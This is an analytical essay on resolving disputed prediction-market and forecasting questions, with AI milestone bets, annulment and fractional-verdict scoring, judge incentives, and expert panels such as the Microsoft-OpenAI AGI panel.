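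After the results, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a team's apparent ability depends heavily on the format. Students would do far better if they had days for each problem, if their leader rewrote the questions or submitted only the best of six answers, or if a team that did badly could withdraw without anyone knowing. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand. Christiano had set rules on several of these points in advance, so he could accept the result without seeming to invent a test to suit it.

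Even so, Christiano and Yudkowsky had predicted slightly different things. Yudkowsky's forecast was that the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's was about an AI built before the olympiad. Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% for a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. The market would resolve yes if either of them acknowledged success, so Yudkowsky could have triggered a yes on his looser reading even if Christiano disagreed. Christiano, who had given the lower probability, was the one who conceded, and his concession is much better evidence of success than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been.

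A third possible purpose of the bet was to learn whether AI could solve the hardest olympiad problems. Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, because he expected machines to fail on ad hoc problems, and he worried that an easy year could produce a gold without much insight. Neither system solved the hardest problem of 2025, so the answer that July was still no. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were all considerably easier than the hardest one Google had solved in 2024, and the sixth was considerably harder, so the contest hardly tested whether the new systems had gone further.

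This is Hart's point about unsettled aims. The wording "gets gold" served several purposes, which seemed to call for the same answer until the results showed that they didn't. A resolver who interprets the question by its purpose then has to choose one of them, and that choice is no more neutral than choosing a definition.

Some forecasters propose a compromise, in which the resolver follows the text where it is clear and the purpose where it is ambiguous. This is sensible, but people disagree about which texts are clear, and they tend to find a text clear when it favours them. The compromise works better if the question's author states what the question is for and whether the text or the purpose governs in a conflict. Traders had something close to this in another olympiad market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, which was about models the public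 could already use. After the exam, some researchers reported that Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five problems with a special series of prompts. The market's author resolved it No, explaining that the challenge was to solve the problems without help from people who knew the solutions. The author also put a stake behind this reading, which few resolvers do, by offering to pay Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if someone got gold from an existing model with a set of prompts that then worked on the 2026 problems too.

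### Declining to say yes or no

A resolver who finds both verdicts unfair can avoid choosing between them, usually by annulling the question, paying both sides 50 cents per contract, or giving a percentage verdict such as 75% yes.

Annulment, an even split and a percentage verdict can treat traders very differently. Suppose one trader paid 10 cents for Yes and another took the opposite side by paying 90 cents for No. Annulment gives both their money back. An even split gives them 50 cents each, so the Yes buyer gains 40 cents on a 10-cent stake and the No buyer loses 40 cents. This looks impartial but rewards whoever held the cheaper side. A percentage verdict of 10% would leave both where they started, while one of 75% would pay the Yes buyer 75 cents.

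Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends percentage verdicts for events that partly or arguably happened. A verdict of 75% on such an event is a ruling on how much it should count, since there is no hidden fact to be unsure about. Christiano planned to use a percentage differently. If he couldn't tell how the olympiad's graders would have marked an answer, he would have given his own probability that the answers deserved a gold, as a measure of his doubt about a hidden fact.

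Another option is to settle the contract at its last market price, as Kalshi did with a disputed contract on a Super Bowl halftime show. This spares the resolver from choosing a number, but it gives traders a reason to manipulate the price. If everyone expects a contract to settle this way, a trader with enough money can buy No, drive Yes down to 1 cent and collect the payout on No.

The text doesn't settle the $10 million question of whether AI is as good as professional forecasters, because the criteria only repeat the title. Reading by purpose means guessing whether traders cared about replacing the professionals or about beating them. A resolver might instead count the seven readings set out earlier, of which three came out yes, two no and two undecided. Three of the five decided readings are yes, so the verdict might be 60%. But leaving out the yes that relies on "no significant difference"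 makes it two out of four, or 50%. Each percentage point moves $100,000 from one side to the other, so someone who persuaded the resolver to drop that reading would move $1 million. Proving that a 50% verdict was corrupt would also be much harder than proving that a plain yes was false.

### How fractional verdicts change the forecast

The Brier score still works when the outcome is a fraction. If a question resolves to a fraction q, a forecast of x scores

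(x − q)²

A forecaster who doesn't know q gets the best expected score by entering the average value they expect q to have. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI clearly passes some test, a 70% chance that it clearly doesn't, and a 20% chance that the result is arguable. The right forecast depends on how the resolver treats an arguable result.

| Treatment of an arguable case | Calculation | Best forecast |
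|---|---|---|
| Counts as no | 0.10 | 10% |
| Annulled | 0.10 ÷ 0.80 | 12.5% |
| Even split | 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Resolves to 75% | 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.75 | 25% |
| Counts as yes | 0.10 + 0.20 | 30% |

The forecaster's view of AI is the same in every row. Someone who sees 10% on one platform and 30% on another might conclude that the two crowds disagree about the technology, when the difference comes only from their resolvers' habits. Prices can mislead in the same way, because a contract that pays $1 on yes and q dollars on an arguable case is worth its average payout, which depends on q.

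Annulment works differently from the other rows. The forecaster can ignore every case that the resolver will throw out, so the best forecast is the chance of a yes given that the question survives. If p is the chance of a yes, and the resolver annuls a share a of the cases that would have been yes and a share b of those that would have been no, the best forecast is

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

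When a and b are equal, they cancel and the best forecast is p. When they differ, the best forecast can be far from p. If p is 30%, the best forecast is 17.6% when the resolver annuls half the yes cases and none of the no cases, and 46% when the resolver annuls half the no cases and none of the yes cases.

Platforms also have to decide how a percentage verdict enters a forecaster's record. Instead of using the squared distance from q, a platform could give the forecaster q parts of the score for a yes and 1 − q parts of the score for a no:

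q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The best forecast is the same under both methods because the extra term doesn't depend on x. But that term adds an unavoidable penalty, which is 0.25 for an even split. On a question that splits evenly, a 50% forecast gets a perfect 0 under the first method and 0.25 under the second, the same as it would get on any ordinary question. This doesn't change the ranking of people who answered the same questions. If they chose their own questions, the first method gives an unfair advantage to anyone who happened to answer many ambiguous ones.

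### What annulment does to a track record

Leaving hard cases unscored can change who looks like the better forecaster, even though nobody gains or loses points on them, because hard cases are not a random sample. Arguments over AI milestone questions usually start when a system has nearly or arguably reached the milestone, since there is little to argue about when nothing has happened.

Take 100 milestone questions. In 60 of them nothing happens, in 20 an AI clearly succeeds, and in 20 it arguably succeeds. A sceptic says 20% every time, and an optimist says 35%. These are their average Brier scores, where lower is better:

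| Treatment of the 20 arguable cases | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| All annulled | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| All count as no | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| Half count as yes | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| All count as yes | 0.280 | 0.243 |

Annulling the arguable cases gives the sceptic the better score, although the optimist would score better if even half of them deserved a yes. It also leaves a recorded success rate of 25%, when the real rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. A researcher who later used these questions to test whether forecasters underestimate AI would be missing the most informative cases. Annulled questions should stay in the published record, with the reason for annulment, so that others can rescore them under different assumptions.

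### Whether losing traders ask for annulment too often

The same Manifold essay on annulment argues that people annul markets too readily, and that demands from traders are a reason to resist. In its example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. If aliens arrive, the market's author collects the winnings. If they don't, the author points out that the question never specified extraterrestrials, starts a debate about fairness and proposes that everyone take their money back. The author can win but can't lose, which in the notation above means that b is large and a is zero.

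An ordinary trader can do this too. A commenter on the essay described someone who notices an ambiguity, says nothing, buys on the reading that pays better and plans to demand annulment if the resolver chooses the other one. Suppose Yes costs 20 cents and has a 10% chance of paying out. The buyer makes 80 cents one time in ten and loses 20 cents the other nine, for an average loss of 10 cents. If complaints get the contract annulled in 60% of the losing cases, the buyer instead makes nearly a cent on average, at the expense of the traders on the other side.

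Annulment also takes money from people who did nothing wrong. On Manifold it unwinds every trade, so someone who correctly predicted a price rise and sold months ago loses the profit. If traders think an annulment is likely, they have less reason to do research.

Defenders of annulment have a good reply to part of this. Losing traders complain whether or not they have a case, so their complaints are weak evidence either way about whether the question was ambiguous. Winning traders have an equal financial incentive to insist that the wording was clear. A resolver who treats every demand for annulment as a trick will sometimes punish people whose reading of an ambiguous sentence was reasonable.

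Some annulments also match what everyone wanted from the bet. One commenter gave the example of Forte, a horse withdrawn on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Bookmakers commonly void bets on a horse that doesn't run, because their customers want to bet on which horse is fastest, not whether a vet will intervene. Another commenter thought the answer to whether Forte would win was clearly no, since he didn't. Either rule is fair if people know it when they bet.

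According to the essay, annulment is acceptable when the criteria provide for it in advance, when an author has changed the criteria after people bet, or when the ambiguity was equally likely to arise however the question turned out. The last condition requires a and b to be equal, which is hard to satisfy for AI questions because most of their disputes are about arguable successes. The Forte example suggests an easier safeguard, listing the grounds for annulment before anyone bets. For an olympiad question, those grounds might include a cancelled contest or leaked problems. They would not include a dispute over whether an unreleased model counts, because the author can settle that with one sentence in the criteria.

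## Decisions by a single judge or platform

Even when the criteria list the grounds for annulment, someone has to decide whether one of them applies. On Manifold, the question's author decides, and on Metaculus, the platform's staff do. At Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, employees and a committee of the board decide.

### Manifold: the author decides

On Manifold, whoever creates a market also resolves it. Co-founder James listed this in the launch announcement as a difference from existing sites, which focused on objective criteria. Creators can use their own judgment, so they can ask questions that only they can answer, such as "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?", an example from Manifold's FAQ.

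Manifold wrote in an early FAQ that "Nothing" would happen if an author resolved a market incorrectly. Traders can now report a verdict to the site's moderators. Manifold's guide for moderators allows them to correct a blatant error, meaning one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the author's reading can be defended, "even if poorly", moderators can comment but not change the verdict. An author who profits from an ambiguous verdict usually gets a warning the first time. After a repeat offence or an obvious fraud, moderators annul or correct the market and report the author for a possible fine or ban. The guide doesn't require anyone to publish reasons, although much of the argument takes place in public comments.

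Moderators also step in when an author becomes inactive. If the answer is obvious and the author hasn't bet, commented or created a market for two weeks, a moderator can resolve the market at once. If the criteria may have been met but people read them differently, moderators first try to reach the author, for a couple of months if necessary. If they can't reach the author, three moderators must agree on one reading, and if they don't agree, they annul the market.

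### Metaculus: staff decide

Under its competition rules of June 2025, Metaculus decides every question in its competitions "at its sole discretion". Any forecaster can object by tagging the administrators in a comment, so an appeal goes to the same group that gave the verdict. Metaculus's FAQ says that a complaint made after a question closes needs stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while it was open. This discourages people from keeping quiet about an ambiguity so that they can demand annulment later.

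Administrators can reverse a mistaken verdict, but they normally don't award new prizes or change the placings once they have announced a tournament's winners, so a forecaster who is later found to be right may still miss out on prize money. The competition rules don't require staff to publish reasons for their verdicts. The rules bar employees, their immediate families and anyone living with them from competing, which removes the most obvious incentive to rule unfairly.

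Instead of yes or no, staff can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't determine which answer they support. A question disputed over the meaning of "as good as" would normally be annulled.

### Kalshi: a regulated exchange decides

When a Kalshi contract expires, staff compare its terms with the source named in them. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive. If an outcome is ambiguous or disputed, an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the company's board can make a binding decision. Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable.

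Traders have no independent appeal, arbitration process or ombudsman, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. One trader who lost money on a wrongly resolved Oscars market said the only recourse was to "Yell at them in discord" (a chat service). Kalshi has publicly explained verdicts that the press covered.

The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), can overrule the exchange on some matters. In July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule that would have forcibly closed some existing trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed the company to honour open trades involving Michigan residents. This power to make an exchange honour trades is different from the power to rule on what a word in a contract means.

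Kalshi can also amend contracts it has already certified, as it did for election contracts in its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025). Its regulator, the CFTC, may change the rules too. In August 2026 the agency's chair, Michael Selig, said it would soon propose changes to how prediction markets operate and list contracts, according to *CFTC Rethinks Rulebook for Prediction Market Era* (2026).

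### When a bribe is worth taking

A judge who cares only about money will sell a false verdict if

bribe > q × (reputation + salary + legal penalty)

q is the chance of getting caught, and the bracket contains what the judge would then lose. Many judges would refuse on principle, but a platform can't easily measure that in advance.

Suppose the $10 million question on AI and professional forecasters consists of ten million Yes contracts that pay $1 each and an equal number of No contracts. The judge is an employee who would lose $2 million in total: $1.2 million in future salary, $300,000 in professional reputation, and $500,000 in fines and legal costs. An attacker who holds Yes contracts that are about to become worthless gains $1 on each if the judge rules Yes.

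| Chance of getting caught | Smallest bribe worth taking | Share of Yes contracts that would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.8 million | 18% |
| 50% | $1 million | 10% |
| 10% | $200,000 | 2% |

A bribed judge's chance of getting caught depends heavily on the question's wording. If the criteria rely on the ten-bot team's score in summer 2026, anyone can look it up and see that a Yes ruling is false. But the judge has more room if the criteria only repeat the title, because he or she can pick a reading that makes the answer yes and defend it sincerely in public. Nobody could then show that money was the reason for the ruling. A trader with 2% of the Yes contracts could afford the bribe.

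Reviewing the verdict wouldn't help much in the second case. Manifold's moderators, for instance, would have to let it stand because it is defensible. Limiting how many contracts one trader may hold would help more, although an attacker can evade the limit by pooling money with others. Publishing the reasons for a verdict also helps, because people can compare them with the judge's earlier rulings.

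Kalshi handled more than $1 billion in trading on the day of the 2026 Super Bowl, so the company would lose far more than $2 million if customers stopped trusting its verdicts. But an employee who takes a bribe risks only a job, a reputation and perhaps a court case. An exchange can reduce the risk of bribery by requiring a second employee to approve verdicts when large sums are at stake, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both.

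Manifold's question authors, at the other extreme, have no salary to lose, and their reputation may belong to an anonymous account that they can delete. This is tolerable because nobody can convert Manifold's play money into cash, but it would be reckless with $10 million at stake.

### Faults that need no bribe

A judge who bets on a question can profit from a dishonest ruling without negotiating a bribe or relying on an accomplice who might talk. Manifold allows judges to bet on questions they resolve. Metaculus bans its staff from entering competitions, which prevents the most direct form of this conflict of interest.

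Judges who resolve a question too early usually mean no harm. Authors on Manifold sometimes resolve a market early because the outcome looks at least 90% certain. Moderators ask them to reopen it but don't insist, and can change the verdict later if the outcome turns out differently. A commenter on *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* defended early verdicts on elections, arguing that resolving as soon as the main news organisations project a winner frees traders' money, and that the author can reverse the few wrong calls. But a reversal can leave people with negative balances, and a real-money exchange would have to recover winnings that people may already have withdrawn.

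Authors can also lose interest, which is a particular danger for AI questions because many of them stay open for years.

### The AGI markets whose author left

A Manifold user called RemNi created markets on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive before each year up to 2048. The description of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* requires a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems "much like a human being" and learn quickly and from experience. When a trader asked how this would be judged, RemNi said the plan was to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, and to write a list of criteria if no suitable one turned up. RemNi never added a list to the description and deleted the account.

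Deleting a Manifold account doesn't delete its markets, so moderators took them over. One moderator, who writes as dreev, asked traders whether to settle these markets the same way as the one behind the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. That market depends on a demanding Turing test, in which judges question an AI and human volunteers by text and try to tell which is which. Several traders objected. One had bet heavily because a Turing test seemed a poor criterion. Another pointed out that the big laboratories try to stop their models from deceiving people, so an AI might pass a test of deception a year or two late.

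The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI that an employer could use in place of someone working from home. A trader replied that this was a weaker standard than RemNi's text, because such a system might do a programmer's job without learning quickly or from experience. Another asked why the criteria should change just because their author had left. Dreev answered that people only wanted to clarify phrases such as "learns quickly", not change the criteria.

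Dreev also disclosed a conflict of interest from betting heavily on No in these markets. Dreev expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, and joked about favouring the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias.

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added the same note to several of the markets, including Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* and *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. In the note, Stralor said they would use *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* as their baseline. That market belongs to dreev, who bets in it, and it relies on the remote-worker idea. Its description included a warning that the definition was a work in progress and that people should not trade yet. It had 40 traders, compared with 341 in the 2026 market that now depended on it.

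Under the note, RemNi's market for a given year automatically resolves No if the baseline market resolves No for that year and every year before it. If the baseline resolves Yes, the moderators will instead "dig into the nitty gritty". This makes a false Yes less likely and a false No more likely, which helps everyone holding No, including dreev.

That doesn't show that dreev steered the outcome. A different moderator made the edit, dreev had publicly disclosed the bets, and several traders wanted a strict definition anyway. But traders who disagreed had nobody independent to appeal to. One trader had already suggested that the price fell because people realised that moderators would decide and be "predictably more conservative". The choice of definition could matter soon. In February 2026 a trader posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, but the 2027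 market was still at 3% that spring.

Dreev has defended authors who bet in their own markets, arguing that traders' trust in an author matters more than whether the author has a stake. Dreev promised to explain the reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to someone else if needed. One trader sold anyway because they thought nobody should bet on markets that involve judgement calls. The promise is a safeguard, but dreev acknowledged that traders would still have to trust dreev to decide when to hand over the decision.

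The moderators could instead have annulled the markets, which Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* allows when an inactive author has left vague criteria. A trader objected that annulling them would take back profits people had made years earlier, and dreev agreed.

Another option is to avoid defining AGI. The contract for Solflare's question *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays Yes if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. A judge can easily apply this rule, but it lets a company determine the outcome with a press release.

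### Whether Cardi B performed

At the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during Bad Bunny's halftime show, without a microphone. Kalshi's contracts on who would perform had drawn $47.3 million in trading across all the listed performers. Kalshi declined to tell Front Office Sports how much of that was on Cardi B. Polymarket's equivalent market drew about $10 million, more than half of it on her.

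Kalshi's rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", so the verdict depended on whether Cardi B had sung. In a statement quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Cardi B's cameo in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show*, Kalshi said this was unclear from the broadcast. It stopped trading and paid the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents made 16 cents, while someone who had bought at 50 cents lost 24.

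Polymarket's rules, which Event Horizon reproduced, required only that Cardi B perform "live and in person", with footage of the show as the main source. The first verdict was Yes, and traders disputed it. One user, quoted in CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*, said nobody would count a cameo as a performance, and another replied that performing doesn't only mean singing. Fortune (2026) expected a final decision on 11 February, but none had come by that night. Steptoe's later analysis gives the outcome as Yes.

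Both verdicts are reasonable under their own rules, because the two platforms asked different questions under nearly the same title. Kalshi's definition was more precise, but it relied on a fact that the broadcast couldn't establish. Polymarket left "performs" undefined, and according to Event Horizon, common sense favoured Yes. Kalshi could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence saying that a performer counts only if the broadcast clearly shows them singing or playing, which would have made the answer No.

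A trader who held Yes on Kalshi complained to the CFTC, alleging that the settlement broke the Commodity Exchange Act and seeking about $3,700. On 11 February, a spokesman declined to comment. At the latest stage Steptoe reports, the CFTC distanced itself from the dispute, emphasising that exchanges run on their own rulebooks, which it does not draft or dictate. It did not give its own view of what "perform" meant.

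### The case for a single judge

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* observes that odd cases are bound to come up when thousands of markets resolve each month. According to the essay, Kalshi has a staff member "with good judgment" decide, while Polymarket holds a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. A staff member can settle most cases within a day. If the same person handles similar questions, traders can also learn how that person interprets a word and plan accordingly.

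A trusted judge also lets a question's author write shorter criteria that leave out remote possibilities. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warned that the more an author tries to specify, the more likely the detailed rules are to diverge from the question people wanted answered.

Traders can ask a single judge about a case before it happens. In dreev's AGI market, someone asked whether AGI in 2025 would make the 2026 option resolve yes too. Dreev said no, added the answer to the description and made the title clearer. Dreev also ruled in advance that an AI both slower and more expensive than a human worker wouldn't count. Each answer prevents a dispute that would otherwise arise once one side knew it was losing. A large group of voters can't easily give binding answers like these, because nobody knows in advance who will vote or how.

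When a verdict goes badly, people also know whom to hold responsible. Three weeks after the Super Bowl, Kalshi had to settle a contract with about $21.7 million in trading on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. He had been killed, and many traders expected a Yes, but the rules called for settlement at the last price before a death. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that the company reimbursed all fees and net losses, although some traders disputed that they had been fully compensated. Kalshi also filed an amendment that stated the death rule more explicitly and let its review committee set a fair value. Kalshi was protecting its reputation, which is the incentive the bribery condition relies on.

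For the $10 million question, a single judge would be most useful before trading opened, when the judge could announce which of the seven readings applied and how large a shortfall still counted as "as good as". The contract ends in 2026, so the same person could probably still apply those decisions, which is much less likely for a market that runs to 2048. Metaculus would be an awkward choice of judge, because it runs the contest between the bots and the professionals and decides which ambiguous questions to drop from it. An exchange with no part in the contest would be a better choice, provided it couldn't settle the contract at the last traded price, which traders can manipulate.

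## Decisions by a panel of experts

An exchange's staff can usually work out who sang at a concert, but they may not know enough about AI to judge whether a program learned a game without human help. A platform can refer questions like that to a panel of AI experts.

### The resolution council of 2019

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, started in 2019, was a group of AI researchers who offered to decide difficult questions for any forecasting project. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber presented the council alongside a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions. The founders intended it for four kinds of question.

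Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had tried. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman strength at Othello just by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, could very probably have done this in time, but nobody bothered to build a strong Othello player with them, so the forecast was wrong as worded. The council could instead say whether it was more than 95% confident that someone with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget would have succeeded.

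Similarity questions compare results from different tests, for example whether a program that plays a new version of the video game Dota 2 is stronger than OpenAI Five, which played an older one. Definition questions ask where a term stops applying, such as how many hints designers can build into a program's rewards before the program no longer counts as learning "from first principles". Valuation questions ask for an opinion, such as how plausible a research programme will seem to a particular evaluator in three years.

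Expertise helps most with the counterfactual and similarity questions, which experts can get right or wrong. On a definition question, the panel has to set a boundary that didn't exist before. On a valuation question, the panel's verdict can't be wrong because the forecast is about the panel's opinion. But the forecaster then has to predict what a few people will think, and needs to know who they will be.

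The founders planned a panel of at least five members, and perhaps more than twenty later. Members would need a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and some understanding of how a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. The founders wanted a mix of employers and research fields. Members would sign a public pledge to answer as well as they could by a set date, meet about once a quarter and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. They would not have to give reasons.

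Projects applied to Parallel Forecast, the company that ran the council, through a form called the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*. The company asked for the exact wording that members would see, and said that forecasters should know it too. It could prepare a briefing for members before they voted, and it chose which requests to accept if there were too many. Only public requests went into an online database.

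Letting members vote without giving reasons saved them time but made the record much less useful. If a panel rules that one program learned from first principles, later forecasters learn the result but can't tell whether a program with slightly more built-in help would also qualify.

The council doesn't seem to have lasted. By 2023, people drafting AI questions for the funder Open Philanthropy were writing "resolution council" as a placeholder for a body still to be set up. The founders had expected each member to spend roughly five to nine hours a quarter on a batch of questions, including overheads, for a symbolic payment. That is 25 to 45 hours a quarter for a council of five. The first round was also due to last only about a year, whereas many AI questions close five or ten years after they open.

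Some later work avoids the need for a verdict. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments when the outcome comes too late or is too hard to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts mostly makes forecasts rather than judging them, but one of its questions asks what share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. One member who changes sides moves that share by a percentage point or less, but could flip a close majority vote from no to yes.

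### A bet with its own test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity the winner names. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), divide the work between two groups of three people. One is a committee that writes the detailed procedures and tries to prevent cheating. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on it or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses somebody who can represent a middle position. If either man is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with a person who best represents the views in his essay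 about the bet.

The committee then appoints three judges, along with three human "foils" whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge chats by text with the three foils and the computer for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

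Without the ranking, a computer could pass by fooling two judges who both thought it the least convincing human of the four.

These rules are much more precise than a phrase such as "human-level intelligence", but they require at least three trials per session without specifying how many the computer has to pass. If it has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, then, ignoring the ranking, it has a 21.6% chance of fooling at least two of the three judges in each trial. Over three independent trials, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once, 12% of passing at least twice and 1% of passing all three. The committee can settle this in its detailed procedures, and should do so before a session starts.

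The short Turing tests reported in the news don't decide the bet. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports on a University of California San Diego study in which AI passed tests of 5 and 15 minutes. In 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show that it had not, although an easier standard would have helped him win.

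Other forecasting questions now depend on the same panel. Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and one copy of the page shows 525 of them at 85%. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also depends on the panel's decision. Kurzweil and Kapor designed their safeguards for a $20,000 charity bet. If an exchange opened a $10 million contract on the outcome, the same three judges would decide it, and the committee would have no control over how much money depended on their decision.

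### Microsoft, OpenAI and the panel that was to verify AGI

Far more money depended on a panel in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Their 2019 agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that this text became public only after it was made an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The definition doesn't specify which humans count or how to measure "most" work, so it has the same problem as "as good as".

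According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when that was. OpenAI could therefore release itself from a major obligation by declaring that AGI had arrived. Willison quotes a December 2024 report that a later agreement added a financial proxy, under which AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. Deciding whether a system is able to generate that much still requires judgment, because nobody can look up profits that a system could earn but hasn't.

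On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of what the panel found.

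The panel as announced could only confirm or reject a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but if OpenAI had a reason to stay quiet about a system that met the definition, the panel could not raise the matter itself.

The companies never published the panel's membership, selection process, criteria or voting rule. When The Verge asked who would pick the experts, OpenAI declined to add details (*OpenAI has an AGI problem*). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had shown in a joint podcast that they had no common definition of AGI. Nadella had earlier dismissed a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and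 Microsoft call AGI pointless*).

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Then on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it would go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, however far its technology had advanced by then, with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the new wording the same way. That is a sensible inference from the terms, but the companies did not say so explicitly.

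The companies announced no declaration of AGI for the panel to verify, so it would be a mistake to say that the panel tried to judge AGI and failed. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI was already making cloud deals with Amazon and Google, and analysts quoted by Foley pointed to regulators' worries about lock-in and both companies' wish to work with more partners.

The change suggests that two well-informed parties preferred a date and a cap to an expert verdict, at least for the payments. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, so if OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, each month's delay in a verdict would add $500 million to what it owed. A company can plan much more easily around a payment that ends in 2030 than around one that ends when unnamed experts agree on a definition. Forecasters can't copy this solution,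 because the answer to a question about AI capability has to depend on technical progress.

### When a majority beats one expert

The classic argument for panels comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each of n judges has the same chance p of finding it, and their errors are independent. With an odd number of judges, the majority is right with probability

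P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n judges are right. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Adding judges pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, but lowers it if each is right less than half the time.

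Independence is the hardest condition to meet because AI experts read the same company reports and trust the same benchmarks. The members of the 2019 council might all have received the same briefing. A simple way to model this is to assume that the judges all follow one shared source half the time and judge independently the other half, and that the shared source is right 70% of the time.

| Judges | Each right 70%, independent | Each right 70%, shared source half the time | Each right 40%, independent |
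|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 31.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 83.7% | 17.4% |

Twenty-one experts who rely on the same source do no better than five independent ones. Even an infinitely large panel of them would be right only 85% of the time, because the shared source misleads everyone the other 15%. A platform would gain more by adding a statistician who doubts the benchmark than by adding another dozen people who rely on it.

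Discussion lets a judge tell the others something they missed, for example that the test answers were in a model's training data. But it can also let a confident judge spread a mistake. Judges can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by writing down their votes privately, discussing the evidence and then voting again.

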